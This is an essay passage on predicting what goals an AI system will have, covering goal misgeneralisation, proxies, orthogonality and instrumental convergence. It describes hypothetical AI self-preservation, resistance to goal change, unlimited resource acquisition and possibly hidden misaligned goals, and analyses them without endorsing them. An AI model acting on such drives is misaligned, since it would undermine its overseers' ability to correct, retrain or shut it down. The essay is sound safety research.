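# Coarse and fine-grained predictions of an AI system's goals

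## Final goals, instrumental goals and how training shapes them

Predicting the goals of an AI system means saying what it will try to bring about in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Researchers disagree about how much anyone can know about this in advance. Some forecasts specify exactly what a system will want, while others describe only a broad property of its wants, such as a tendency to gather resources. The subject belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and draws on the philosophy of action, decision theory and the study of how neural networks learn.

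The question becomes practical when a developer must say what a capable system would do if nobody could stop it. In April 2026 Anthropic addressed it for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The company did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risks under assessment, although it had observed a willingness to perform misaligned actions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had earlier reviewed Anthropic's risk report on a previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and set out the claims behind the company's case. Anthropic predicted that any model produced by its current training practices in the near future was relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals. It also claimed that its tests had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. These claims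 concern goals the model probably lacks and do not identify any that it has.

### What it means to ascribe a goal

People explain a thermostat by saying that it tries to keep a room at a certain temperature, whether or not anything inside the device represents that aim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for this strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the strategy is pragmatic and assumes nothing about what the system is really like.

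Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, use "want" in much this way. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that an AI system wants something if it behaves as though it does, meaning that it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. They make no claim about feelings. *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, gives the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does, but it drops any particular plan at once when the position changes. People ascribe a goal to a system when they see this combination of a fixed end and flexible means.

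Other philosophers hold that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for such a representation in a language model that writes code. They prompted the model to program two to four small tasks in order, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) whose output encoded a task a few tokens before the code for it began. They then fed this output into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was under way. The answer matched the coming code about 60% of the time when the output came from the end of the preceding line, and over 90% of the time when it came from the indentation that followed. When they transplanted the same output into a half-written program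 in another programming language, the model usually programmed the same task there, in different code.

So a language model can have an internal state that works like a short-term intention. But the prompt had spelled out each of these tasks, and Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the prompt to recover the current task, since its architecture does not let it carry the state forward for long. The experiment does not show what goals, if any, a model has when no prompt gives it a task. It may have no stable ones. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) notes that a language model may answer inconsistently from one user or prompt to the next, which counts against crediting it with real beliefs and desires. It also allows that if people find it useful, perhaps indispensable, to describe AI systems as agents, that is good evidence that they are agents.

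Even when a system is clearly pursuing a goal, it can be hard to tell which one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use the example of a mouse heading for cheese in a maze. Its behaviour fits the goals of eating this piece of cheese, eating any cheese, and staving off hunger. More generally, if one goal is described by *n* statements and another by the same statements plus one more, observation is often not enough to tell which of the two an agent has. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system. The example doesn't require so strong a conclusion, because changing the maze, for instance by offering bread, can separate the mouse's candidate goals. It does show that a goal ascribed from behaviour in one setting is only as precise as that setting allows.

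A second distinction is between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help to achieve other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of tax returns, which people file to avoid trouble and not because they have a drive to file them. People usually value their own survival for its own sake, but Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial agent might place no final value on survival and still protect itself in order to finish its work.

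The distinction matters for prediction because an agent drops an instrumental goal when it stops being useful. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi, in a situation where promoting human welfare happens to be the best way to get more digits. The agent promotes human welfare, but if it later expects to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour changes at once, with no warning in its earlier record. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this to testing and argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, because behaving well is useful to systems with other goals too. The paper adds that the evidence for deliberate scheming by current systems is limited and often anecdotal.

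### How training leaves a proxy in place of the target

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers with fixed rules for turning an input into an output. During training, a formula called the loss function scores each output the network produces. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates how a small change to each number would have affected the score, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that improves it. After many repetitions, the network performs well. Engineers don't write a goal into the network at any point. The score depends only on the output, so the algorithm doesn't check which goal, if any, led to a good one.

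This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they call AI systems "grown, not crafted". As the two explain in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, engineers write readable code, but that code adjusts the numbers that make up the AI system. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, has compared designing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses a squirrel that hoards nuts to illustrate a proxy, which is something that went along with the training target (here, reproduction) and took hold in its place. Food is scarce in winter, and among the ancestors of today's squirrels, those with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more often. Over time the instinct became a compulsion. The squirrel hoards because it wants to, not as part of a plan to breed in spring, and it may not even know that hoarding leaves it with food later. A squirrel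 that wanted only to pass on its genes, and worked out that this required a winter store, might well do the job better, since real squirrels leave more than 70% of their nuts unrecovered in the few studies the paper mentions. But such a squirrel would need to understand winter, food and mating and how they connect, and its ancestors had to survive the winter long before they had brains capable of that.

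The order of events matters a lot in this story, because a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before anyone rewards it for being helpful. It may therefore already have the concept that the squirrel's ancestors lacked. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but maintains that both processes find simple, barely adequate solutions first and build on those. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, without relying on shallow instincts, that the training data are ambiguous. "Do what is helpful" and "do what makes people say you were helpful" fit the same record of approving users equally well, so training on that record cannot select the first over the second. They point to recent chatbots' well-known flattery as a sign that the chatbots learned the second. But a habit with no goal behind it would produce the same flattery, and they themselves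 compare the flattery to the squirrel's instinct.

Researchers call the general phenomenon goal misgeneralisation. The system learns to competently pursue something other than what the developers intended, even though their specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from the more familiar case in which developers reward the wrong thing by mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough for the system to learn robust skills rather than memorise sequences of actions, and there must be a proxy that matches the intended objective in training but differs from it in other situations. Even when both hold, whether the system learns the proxy depends mostly on its inductive biases, meaning the tendency of the network and the training algorithm to favour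 some solutions over others. These biases often favour proxies, for example because proxies supply feedback more often than the real objective does.

Further training may fail to correct the error if the proxy and the target rarely differ. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that one training situation in a thousand separates the proxy from the target. A system that pursues the proxy perfectly then loses at most 0.001 from its average score, so training gives it almost no pressure to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this point about training that maximises the average score. It proposes judging a system by its worst shortfall from the best achievable score, so that a rare situation counts in full. It reports promising results, but the method can only help with situations that the training environment can produce.

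The difference between proxy and target may therefore show only off-distribution, in conditions unlike those in training. If hoarding and breeding went together in every ancestral winter, observing a squirrel in those winters could not have shown which of the two it was after. We would expect a squirrel in a warm enclosure with food all year to keep burying nuts, much as people kept liking sugar after they could make ice cream. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with the usual way software fails in new conditions, which is through incompetence. A better model of the world improves an incompetent system, but it may make a system that plans well toward the wrong goal worse, because the system gets better at reaching that goal.

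### The orthogonality thesis

Knowing the training target thus leaves many candidates for what a system will want, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis suggests that knowing the system is intelligent would not narrow them down. The thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a highly intelligent agent could use that skill even for a pointless goal such as counting grains of sand.

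He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex motives, and an agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. His view is also compatible with there being moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, since an agent might plan excellently but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the separation is unrealistic. What an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is tied to its values from the start. This is a reasonable point about which minds are likely to arise, but Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and he says in a footnote that it does not imply that any given combination of intelligence and final goal would be easy to build. *Will artificial agents pursue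 power by default?* (2025) also reads the thesis modestly, as the claim that making a system highly capable does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal. This does not imply that all goals are equally likely. A forecaster who wants probabilities needs other evidence, such as how the system came about.

### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Bostrom warns against concluding that the behaviour of a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, is unpredictable. He names at least three ways one could try to predict its motivation.

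The first way to predict a system's goals is through design competence. If the designers can engineer a system so that it stably pursues a goal of their choosing, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. This route gives the most detailed prediction, the final goal itself, and could do so before the system exists, given knowledge of who will build it and what they will want, but it also requires the strongest assumptions. MIRI argues that present methods fall well short because developers have no technique for putting a particular inner property into a network or verifying that it is there. Anthropic's forecast about its own training practices relies on a much weaker form of design competence. It requires only that training makes one dangerous class of goals unlikely, so its prediction is correspondingly less detailed.

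Prediction through inheritance applies to a digital mind made directly from a human one, as in whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular person's brain. Such a mind might keep the person's motives, perhaps even after enhancement had made it superintelligent. The forecast would be about as detailed as our knowledge of that person, giving a rich picture of their character but no precise statement of any single goal. It assumes a faithful copy, and Bostrom cautions that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt the person's values. Prediction through inheritance, as he describes it, does not cover today's language models, because they learn from what people have written, which is a record of human behaviour and not a copy of a human brain.

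Convergent instrumental reasons let us predict some of an agent's likely instrumental goals without knowing its final goal. Some things, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, are useful for so many ends that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to seek them, a claim that later authors have tried to prove formally. We can't infer the final goal or the agent's actions this way, and Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might pursue even a foreseeable instrumental goal by means that no human would think of. The method works only if the agent plans well enough to recognise these reasons, so he expects it to become more useful as intelligence increases. It also depends on the agent's situation, since an agent that arrives after its rivals have taken all the available resources, for example, may have no opportunity to expand.

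Bostrom's first two routes to predicting an agent's goals, design and inheritance, fit a network trained by gradient descent poorly, because its engineers choose a training target without installing a goal and no individual human serves as its template. The third, convergent instrumental reasons, applies to any capable agent and so doesn't depend on how the network was made. Bostrom's list doesn't include using the training process, including the target and the proxies that correlated with it, to predict which goals a system is likely to end up with.

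## What makes a prediction of goals coarse or fine

Bostrom's routes lead to forecasts that vary widely in detail, from the final goal itself to a few likely instrumental goals. One way to compare these forecasts is to treat each as a claim that the agent's true goal is in a particular set of possible goals.

A prediction of an AI system's goals is coarser when the set of goals it covers is larger. "It wants to calculate the digits of pi" covers a single goal, while "It wants to solve mathematical problems" covers that goal and many others, such as factoring large numbers. A fine-grained prediction specifies the final goal or a very small set of candidates. An intermediate prediction specifies the kind of motive, such as seeking reward, but not its exact content. A coarse prediction specifies only a property that a large set of possible goals share. The boundaries between these levels are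 vague, but when one prediction covers all the goals another does and more, it is clearly the coarser of the two.

If a fine prediction is true, every coarse prediction whose set contains it is also true. For example, a system that wants the digits of pi wants to solve a mathematical problem. The reverse doesn't hold, because the larger set contains other goals that the system might have instead. A coarse prediction is therefore at least as probable as any finer one inside it, and a person can consistently reject every proposed fine prediction while being confident of a coarse one. Proof that a system has no interest in mathematics refutes the prediction about pi, but proof that it doesn't care about pi barely weakens the prediction about mathematics.

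Many pairs of forecasts, such as "it wants approval" and "it plans decades ahead", overlap without either implying the other. To say which is coarser, someone has to count or weigh the goals that fit each forecast, and the answer then depends on how they list those goals. Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008) describes a man who mistakenly puts his chances of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because he counts two outcomes, winning and not winning.

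People also tend to assume that a more detailed forecast is better informed. The same essay quotes a remark that trial lawyers rarely tell a jury the defendant killed either to hide an embezzlement, or out of jealousy, or in revenge for a blocked promotion, which would make the lawyer sound unsure. But if the evidence supports all of these motives and each leads to the same verdict, the claim that at least one of them is right is more probable than any single one.

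The wording of a forecast can hide how coarse it is. Yudkowsky uses the term "antiprediction" for a forecast that sounds startlingly specific but rules out only a small region of the possibilities, which looks large to us because of human experience. His example is that aliens won't have a sense of humour. This sounds like a claim about an odd feature of aliens, but it allows every possible mind except those with humour.

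Carl Shulman objected in a comment that useful traits tend to recur, so humour in humans is some reason to expect it elsewhere. Another reader answered that there are almost certainly many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves, and that a mind with no social life might not benefit from it at all. Shulman's general point holds even if he is wrong about humour. A small set of minds can be likely if the process that produces minds favours it, so the size of a set doesn't settle its probability. The same applies to Anthropic's forecast that its models probably lack dangerous coherent goals, which also rules out a class of goals. Nobody has shown that this class is small, so the forecast has to rest on evidence about how the company trains its models.

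### An example with 100 goals

As a made-up example, suppose that a system has exactly one final goal, and that it is equally likely to be any of 100 candidates. Gathering energy would help with 97 of them. The other three are goals like switching itself off at once, for which more energy is no use. A forecaster who tries to name the goal has a 1% chance of being right, while one who predicts only that the system will gather energy has a 97% chance.

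Information theory measures the uncertainty about a question in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. With 100 equally likely goals, the uncertainty about which one the system has is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The uncertainty about whether it will gather energy is much smaller:

−(0.97 × log₂ 0.97 + 0.03 × log₂ 0.03) ≈ 0.19 bits.

A correct coarse prediction may do little to narrow down the goal. Seeing the system gather energy eliminates only three of the 100 candidates, which lowers the forecaster's uncertainty about the goal from 6.64 bits to 6.60. Seeing the system ignore energy would leave only three candidates and lower the uncertainty to 1.58 bits, but the forecaster expects to see that only 3% of the time.

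Suppose the 100 goals also fall into five families of twenty, one of which consists of different ways of seeking reward. An intermediate prediction, which names the family, has a 20% chance of being right, and the uncertainty about the family is 2.32 bits. Someone who learned the family would still have 4.32 bits of uncertainty about the exact goal, and their best guess would be right 5% of the time.

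These results depend on all 100 goals being equally likely. If good evidence raised the probability of one goal to 90% and left the other 99 to share the rest evenly, the uncertainty about the exact goal would drop to about 1.13 bits, and a fine prediction would be right nine times out of ten. If the favoured goal needed no energy, "it will gather energy" would be right only about one time in ten. A fine prediction can therefore be more reliable than a coarse one. The coarse forecast did well at first because nearly all of the probability was on goals that need energy.

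Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this kind of confidence with an ice cube. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after someone drops it into hot water, but almost every path ends with the ice melted. Quirk likes the passage as a starting point but objects that the comparison with physics suggests a certainty close to that of natural law. The objection is fair, because physicists can show that nearly all the paths lead to melted ice, while the figure of 97 in the example above was simply given. For a real AI system, someone has to argue that nearly all of its likely goals have the property in question.

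### What a coarse forecast can be about

A coarse forecast may be about the system's instrumental goals, such as gathering energy, or about the family its final goal belongs to. It may also be about the final goal's structure, meaning how far into the future it extends and how easily the system can satisfy it, or about the kind of error that occurred in training, such as the system learning a proxy. All of these fit the definition above because each marks out a set of final goals, but knowing one doesn't necessarily help predict the others.

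In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that helps separate coarse predictions from fine ones. They imagine an AI system whose owner has trained it to paint a barn red. The system may have come to like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks from the owner, or seeing bright colours. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn red, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the system would most likely end up with a whole collection of such preferences.

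A forecaster could expect the system to err by wanting something that went along with red barns in training, but could not tell from that which family of goals it would have. Movement, approval and colour have little in common, and the barn looks the same whichever of these the system wants.

We can't infer the structure from the family either. A system that likes bright colours might be content with one bright wall this afternoon, or it might want as much bright surface as possible for the next thousand years. The structure can matter more than the family for predicting instrumental goals. Systems that want as much colour, movement or approval as possible over a very long time could all use a large supply of energy, but a system content with one wall has much less reason to collect more than the job takes. So someone who knows the structure could forecast that a system will gather energy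 without knowing whether it cares about colour or approval.

Human reproduction shows how a prediction can be right about the general kind of goal but wrong about the exact goal. An observer who knew that natural selection favors reproduction might have predicted that people would want something related to having children, and many people do. The more specific prediction that people want as many copies of their genes as possible would have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, and most people showed no interest.

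Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll about a shady "superbeing" who offers, for one dollar, to put one of your chromosomes in each of a million children born next year. A person has 46 chromosomes, so this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% declined. At a price of $10,000, the share who would accept fell to 30%. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are not a representative sample and some may have refused because they distrusted the superbeing. People's behavior when the real banks opened is better evidence for the same point.

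Predicting that an AI system will be "curious" can blur the line between an instrumental goal and a final one. Almost any capable agent has some use for information, but human curiosity is more than a habit of collecting useful facts. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from the book's supplement, describes how people feel fond of their own curiosity and feel some kinship with a raccoon that fiddles with a sealed container in the trash. That fondness requires further machinery in the brain, which connects to other human ideals. A system could have none of this and still investigate its surroundings thoroughly because doing so serves its plans. Someone who correctly predicted that it would seek information could therefore be wrong to predict that it would value discovery for its own sake.

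### The ice cream argument

The best-known argument that we cannot make fine predictions uses food as its example. The human taste for sweetness is a proxy, like the squirrel's urge to hoard nuts. Sweet food tended to nourish our ancestors, and according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, natural selection connected the taste of sugar directly to an existing system of pleasure. People therefore want tasty food even when they know it is bad for them.

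Yudkowsky and Soares then ask what alien observers could have predicted from this history. In Signore Galilei's summary of the answer (*I ate bear fat, to prove a point*, 2025), aliens who had studied human evolution closely could work out that people would crave fat and sugar, and might even predict the craving for salt. If asked to name a food, however, they might suggest raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not suggest ice cream.

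Bear fat with honey fits the description better than ice cream does. Honey is about 82% sugar and rendered animal fat is almost pure fat, so an equal mix contains about 41% sugar and 50% fat, while ice cream typically contains about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Yudkowsky used to say that nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. When a critic pointed out that honey poured over animal fat contains more, he conceded the point but said the analogy had, if anything, become more meaningful, since ice cream's appeal now had to depend on properties such as its coldness, which have no obvious connection with what our ancestors ate.

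The aliens correctly predict that people's favourite foods will be fatty, sweet and salty. Bear fat with honey and ice cream both fit that description, but the aliens don't know how people would rank such foods. The ranking makes no practical difference while people can get only a few of these foods, but it matters once they can make nearly any of them. Quirk mostly accepts the analogy but sees a weak point in its assumption that an AI system will grow smarter and invent new options for itself. Quirk is not convinced that Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that AI systems will be creative enough to do this.

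The argument also seems to assume that the aliens' guess is bad, and in November 2025 Signore Galilei tested this. The blogger served bear fat with honey and salt flakes at a gathering of bloggers, using rendered fat because raw fat may carry parasites. Around ten people came, and six filled in a survey rating the snack and ice cream out of ten. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both a ten. Nobody rated the bear fat below seven, and each food averaged 8.5.

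Six answers from people who volunteered to eat bear fat can't show how the public would rate it. The tasters compared a fresh snack, made with fancy honey, with their memory of ice cream. Many of them probably knew the argument, and some may have enjoyed the novelty or the joke. A blind tasting of both foods with strangers would be a much better test, and people might well prefer the ice cream.

The tasting shows that some people enjoy the food the aliens named, which is a small success for the broader forecast. Similar foods are popular, and people don't eat them as a joke. One guest suggested whipping the fat as in akutaq, a traditional Arctic treat. If the fat doesn't have to be raw or come from a bear, the description is close to maple-glazed bacon, which factories produce in quantity.

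### Enjoying something and producing it

Signore Galilei still thinks the argument has some merit, because ice cream is what people mass-produce and send to grocery stores. A forecast that people would enjoy bear fat if they came across it does not tell us what they will usually eat. Similarly, a reader of the post had always taken the argument to mean that the aliens would be wrong to expect the snack to become a major treat, not that they would be silly to expect people to like it.

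The same distinction applies to a powerful AI system. Suppose a forecaster correctly describes one possible world that the system would approve of if it found itself there. We still couldn't predict which world the system would bring about, because there may be many others that it would like at least as much, some of them easier to reach. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know what its options are, how hard each one is to achieve and how the agent ranks them, and a forecast of its final goal gives us at most the ranking.

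If ice cream succeeded because of its cost, though, the analogy has a problem. Suppose people prefer bear fat and eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm. As technology removed that obstacle, people would switch to bear fat, and the aliens' guess would become more accurate as humans grew more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares need the opposite, since they expect a system's behaviour to drift further from what training would suggest as its power grows. They could reply that a civilisation able to design any food, or to redesign its own taste buds, would soon abandon both foods for something stranger. That seems plausible, but the ice cream example does not establish it.

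### Whether ice cream was predictable

Some readers of the post thought that the aliens had not tried very hard. A species that wants a lot of some food will choose one that it can produce in quantity, and bears are a poor choice. Roughly nine-tenths of the food energy is lost at each step from plants to plant-eaters to meat-eaters, and bears eat some meat. They are also dangerous, breed slowly and don't live in herds. Milk is easier to produce in quantity than body fat because the farmer doesn't have to kill the animal. The readers also pointed out that a large helping of pure fat tends to make people feel sick, whereas the stomach can handle more cream because its fat is dispersed in water. An alien who had thought about farming and digestion would have ruled out bear fat and expected something made from cream and plant sugar.

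Other readers suspected hindsight. It is easy to find reasons for ice cream when one already knows that people came to prefer it, and much harder to make an equally precise new prediction. In a fair test, the person would forecast some other product of evolution that they know nothing about, before looking up the answer. Nobody in the exchange made such a forecast. The explanation also uses a lot of information, such as how mammals feed their young, which animals people can tame and how parasites spread. We probably know much less about the circumstances of a future superintelligence.

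The main defender of the reply answered that aliens who cared about the question would gather newer evidence instead of relying on reasoning from the distant past. They could watch what humans had already done with wolves and infer that humans would do the same with other animals, or they could feed a few people a bowl of pure fat and see what happened. People kept livestock for a very long time before ice cream became common, so the aliens would have had plenty of opportunities to correct a bad guess. This is a good answer, but it changes the question by replacing a single forecast from the training history with a series of forecasts that the aliens revise as the outcome gets closer. It therefore helps only if the evidence arrives in time.

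Even this defender granted that cream and plant sugar are the easy part and that ice cream is harder to predict. The reply therefore explains how the aliens could refine a coarse prediction into an intermediate one. It doesn't explain very well why the cream should be frozen, and "ice cream" is itself a set of foods, with no sharp boundary separating it from gelato, frozen yogurt and milkshakes. How predictable human tastes seem depends partly on how precise the prediction has to be.

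### Cheap detectors of subgoals

Falk Lieder made a more general case for predictability in January 2026, in a discussion of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025). Robin Hanson, an economist, objects there that the book's argument would condemn all of our changed descendants, not only AI. Hanson paraphrases the book as saying that it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, the artificial sweetener sucralose, or sex with contraception. Lieder replied that he thinks all of these were predictable.

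Lieder starts from the fact that any real agent has limited resources. An agent that evolution or training has shaped to do well under such limits should have detectors, mechanisms that register when it has achieved an important subgoal, such as eating something rich in energy. A detector can check only a few features, with limited precision. The features it checks carefully should be the ones that affected success in the training environment. If something new matches on those features but differs on others, the detector will respond as though the agent had achieved the subgoal.

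Sucralose is a clear case. In the ancestral environment, a sweet taste was a good sign of sugar, and our ancestors didn't need to tell sugar apart from calorie-free sweeteners, so a detector that checked for sweetness and ignored calories was good enough. The book's supplement contains an even clearer example, although Lieder doesn't use it. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and when researchers built visible leaks that made no noise, the beavers ignored them. Natural leaks make a noise, so a beaver that listened for water had little need to look for it.

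Lieder concludes that many similar failures in AI systems should be predictable from the data or simulated environments used to train them. Developers could then prevent the failures, reduce the harm, or keep the systems away from inputs likely to fool them. He compares this last option to outlawing highly addictive drugs, which imitate the brain's signals that it has achieved a subgoal.

If Lieder is right, we can use the training process to predict what kind of error a system will make and to narrow down the circumstances that will trigger it, rather than just predict that something will go wrong. But the forecaster has to know which features a detector checks. These look obvious for taste, partly because we already know about sweeteners. In a neural network, researchers would have to discover the features, and the claim would be much more convincing if they used them to predict which inputs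 would fool a system before anyone had tried those inputs.

Erich Grunewald replied that Lieder's account works for the simple cases but probably not for the complex ones. He doubted that it explains why peacocks like giant colourful tails. He also listed human activities that seem impossible to predict from natural selection under constraints, such as poetry, chess, comedy, monasticism and philosophy. These activities are widespread and important in human life, and they are either far removed from any detector of a subgoal or related to one in a complicated way.

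A defender of Lieder could look for detectors behind these activities too. Poetry might appeal to a sensitivity to patterns in speech, and comedy might satisfy a wish for company. But such explanations are easy to construct afterwards, so they are open to the same charge of hindsight as the explanation of ice cream. Monasticism is especially hard to explain this way, because monks give up sex and often rich food, two of the rewards the account explains best. Although the list doesn't refute the account for cases like sucralose, it suggests that the account covers only part of what a mind ends up wanting, and perhaps a smaller part in minds that reflect, learn from one another and build a culture.

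Grunewald allowed that Lieder's model might show that failures of generalisation are very likely, even if it can't predict many of the specific ones. He was not sure this would help much in practice with building safer AI, though he said he might be wrong. His doubt applies most clearly to Lieder's proposal to keep systems away from the inputs that fool them. A developer who knows only that a system will misgeneralise somewhere has a reason to test it widely, but doesn't know which inputs to keep away from it.

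## Predicting instrumental drives without knowing the final goal

In the made-up example, 97 of the 100 possible goals gave the system a reason to gather energy, and the forecast that it would do so was only as reliable as that figure. Bostrom proposes predicting an agent's behaviour from instrumental goals that are useful for almost any final goal. This works only if most of the final goals a real agent might have would give it reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

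The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of the thesis in two papers in 2008. Bostrom reports that Omohundro expected all advanced AI systems to have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In his own 2012 version, Bostrom argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and sometimes resists.

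The idea predates concern about AI. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* compares it with political philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", which people would want regardless of their idea of a good life. Rawls used these goods to argue for principles of justice. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue that a superintelligence could be dangerous even if its only goal were to calculate more digits of pi.

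### The proposed drives and the reasons for them

Bostrom proposes five instrumental goals, starting with self-preservation. An agent whose final goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve that goal if it still exists then.

An agent also has reason to protect its final goals from change, because it will do more to achieve its present goals in the future if it still has them. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving goals matters even more than survival, since a program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. But he allows that an agent might sometimes change its own final goals. If others can inspect its goals, it might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, so that they will trust it to keep a deal. It might also delete a part of its goals that takes a lot of storage and almost never makes a difference.

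Better reasoning and more information usually improve an agent's decisions, so Bostrom expects many agents to seek cognitive enhancement, but only where the benefit justifies the resources it takes. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. Similarly, a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock, when it has less need to process information.

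Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. The agent still has to weigh this against the effort and resources needed to obtain the technology and learn to use it. Whether an agent benefits also depends on its goals. Handloom weavers, for example, had good reasons to oppose the mechanised loom, even though it made textile production more efficient.

The last item is resources. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, and self-replicating space probes would make distant resources easy to collect. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences, or to build computers that work out how to run the planet better.

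He extends this to an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there were 32, then check again, and keep acquiring resources for further checks. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as checking has no relevant downside and it has nothing better to do. If the chance of a mistake has fallen to one in a million, another check can raise the chance of success by at most one in a million, so even a tiny downside would make the agent stop. We can use the argument to predict unlimited acquisition for this agent only if we also know that it sees no downside at all to continuing.

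### From useful to likely

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), points out that the instrumental convergence thesis contains two claims, that resources, technology and so on would be valuable for an agent to have, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Forecasting behaviour requires the second claim. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to accumulate resources on the way to the shop.

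One could reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at so little cost that it would always take them. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so a forecaster who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires while claiming to know nothing about its final goal. The reply is stronger for costs such as energy or the risk of failure, which would fall with ability for many different goals, but the agent in a hurry to deliver milk would still object to the delay of acquiring resources.

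Sharadin raises a related problem with Bostrom's argument, which needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin asks what "promote" means. On one common account, an act promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable. Another account appeals to how well the act fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither supports the dangerous conclusion. This dispute is about when an agent has a reason to do something. A forecaster can partly avoid it by asking which option an agent with unknown goals would choose, a question that several mathematical treatments address.

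### The theorems about power

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved some of the best-known results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* explains, they used the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. An agent moves forever among a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward. It tries to maximise the total, with later rewards counting for less. "Power" here roughly means how many options the agent keeps open. The theorems show that in suitable environments, the best behaviour tends towards power for most ways of assigning rewards to states. Turner and colleagues define "most" without favouring particular goals by considering what happens when the same rewards are swapped between states.

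In 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that these and similar results don't show what they are meant to show and, in particular, give no strong support to worries about an AI catastrophe. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic but also finds the theorems too narrow. They assume that the agent's goal is a sum of separate rewards over time, and they assume a lot about its surroundings. An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, for example, divides the world into regions and sets rules for how resources used in one step produce new resources in the next. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, so a theorem about one kind of goal in one kind of situation can support only part of it.

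### Gallow's randomly selected desires

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if its desires were drawn at random. He grants this assumption for the sake of argument, although he thinks it fair to object that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task.

In his model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, and the agent's desires assign a number to each world according to how well it satisfies them. Before we learn anything about the agent, the expected value of this number is the same for every world, and the number is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that value. Learning the number for one world doesn't help us predict the others. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for the worlds the act might lead to, weighted by the probability of each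 world.

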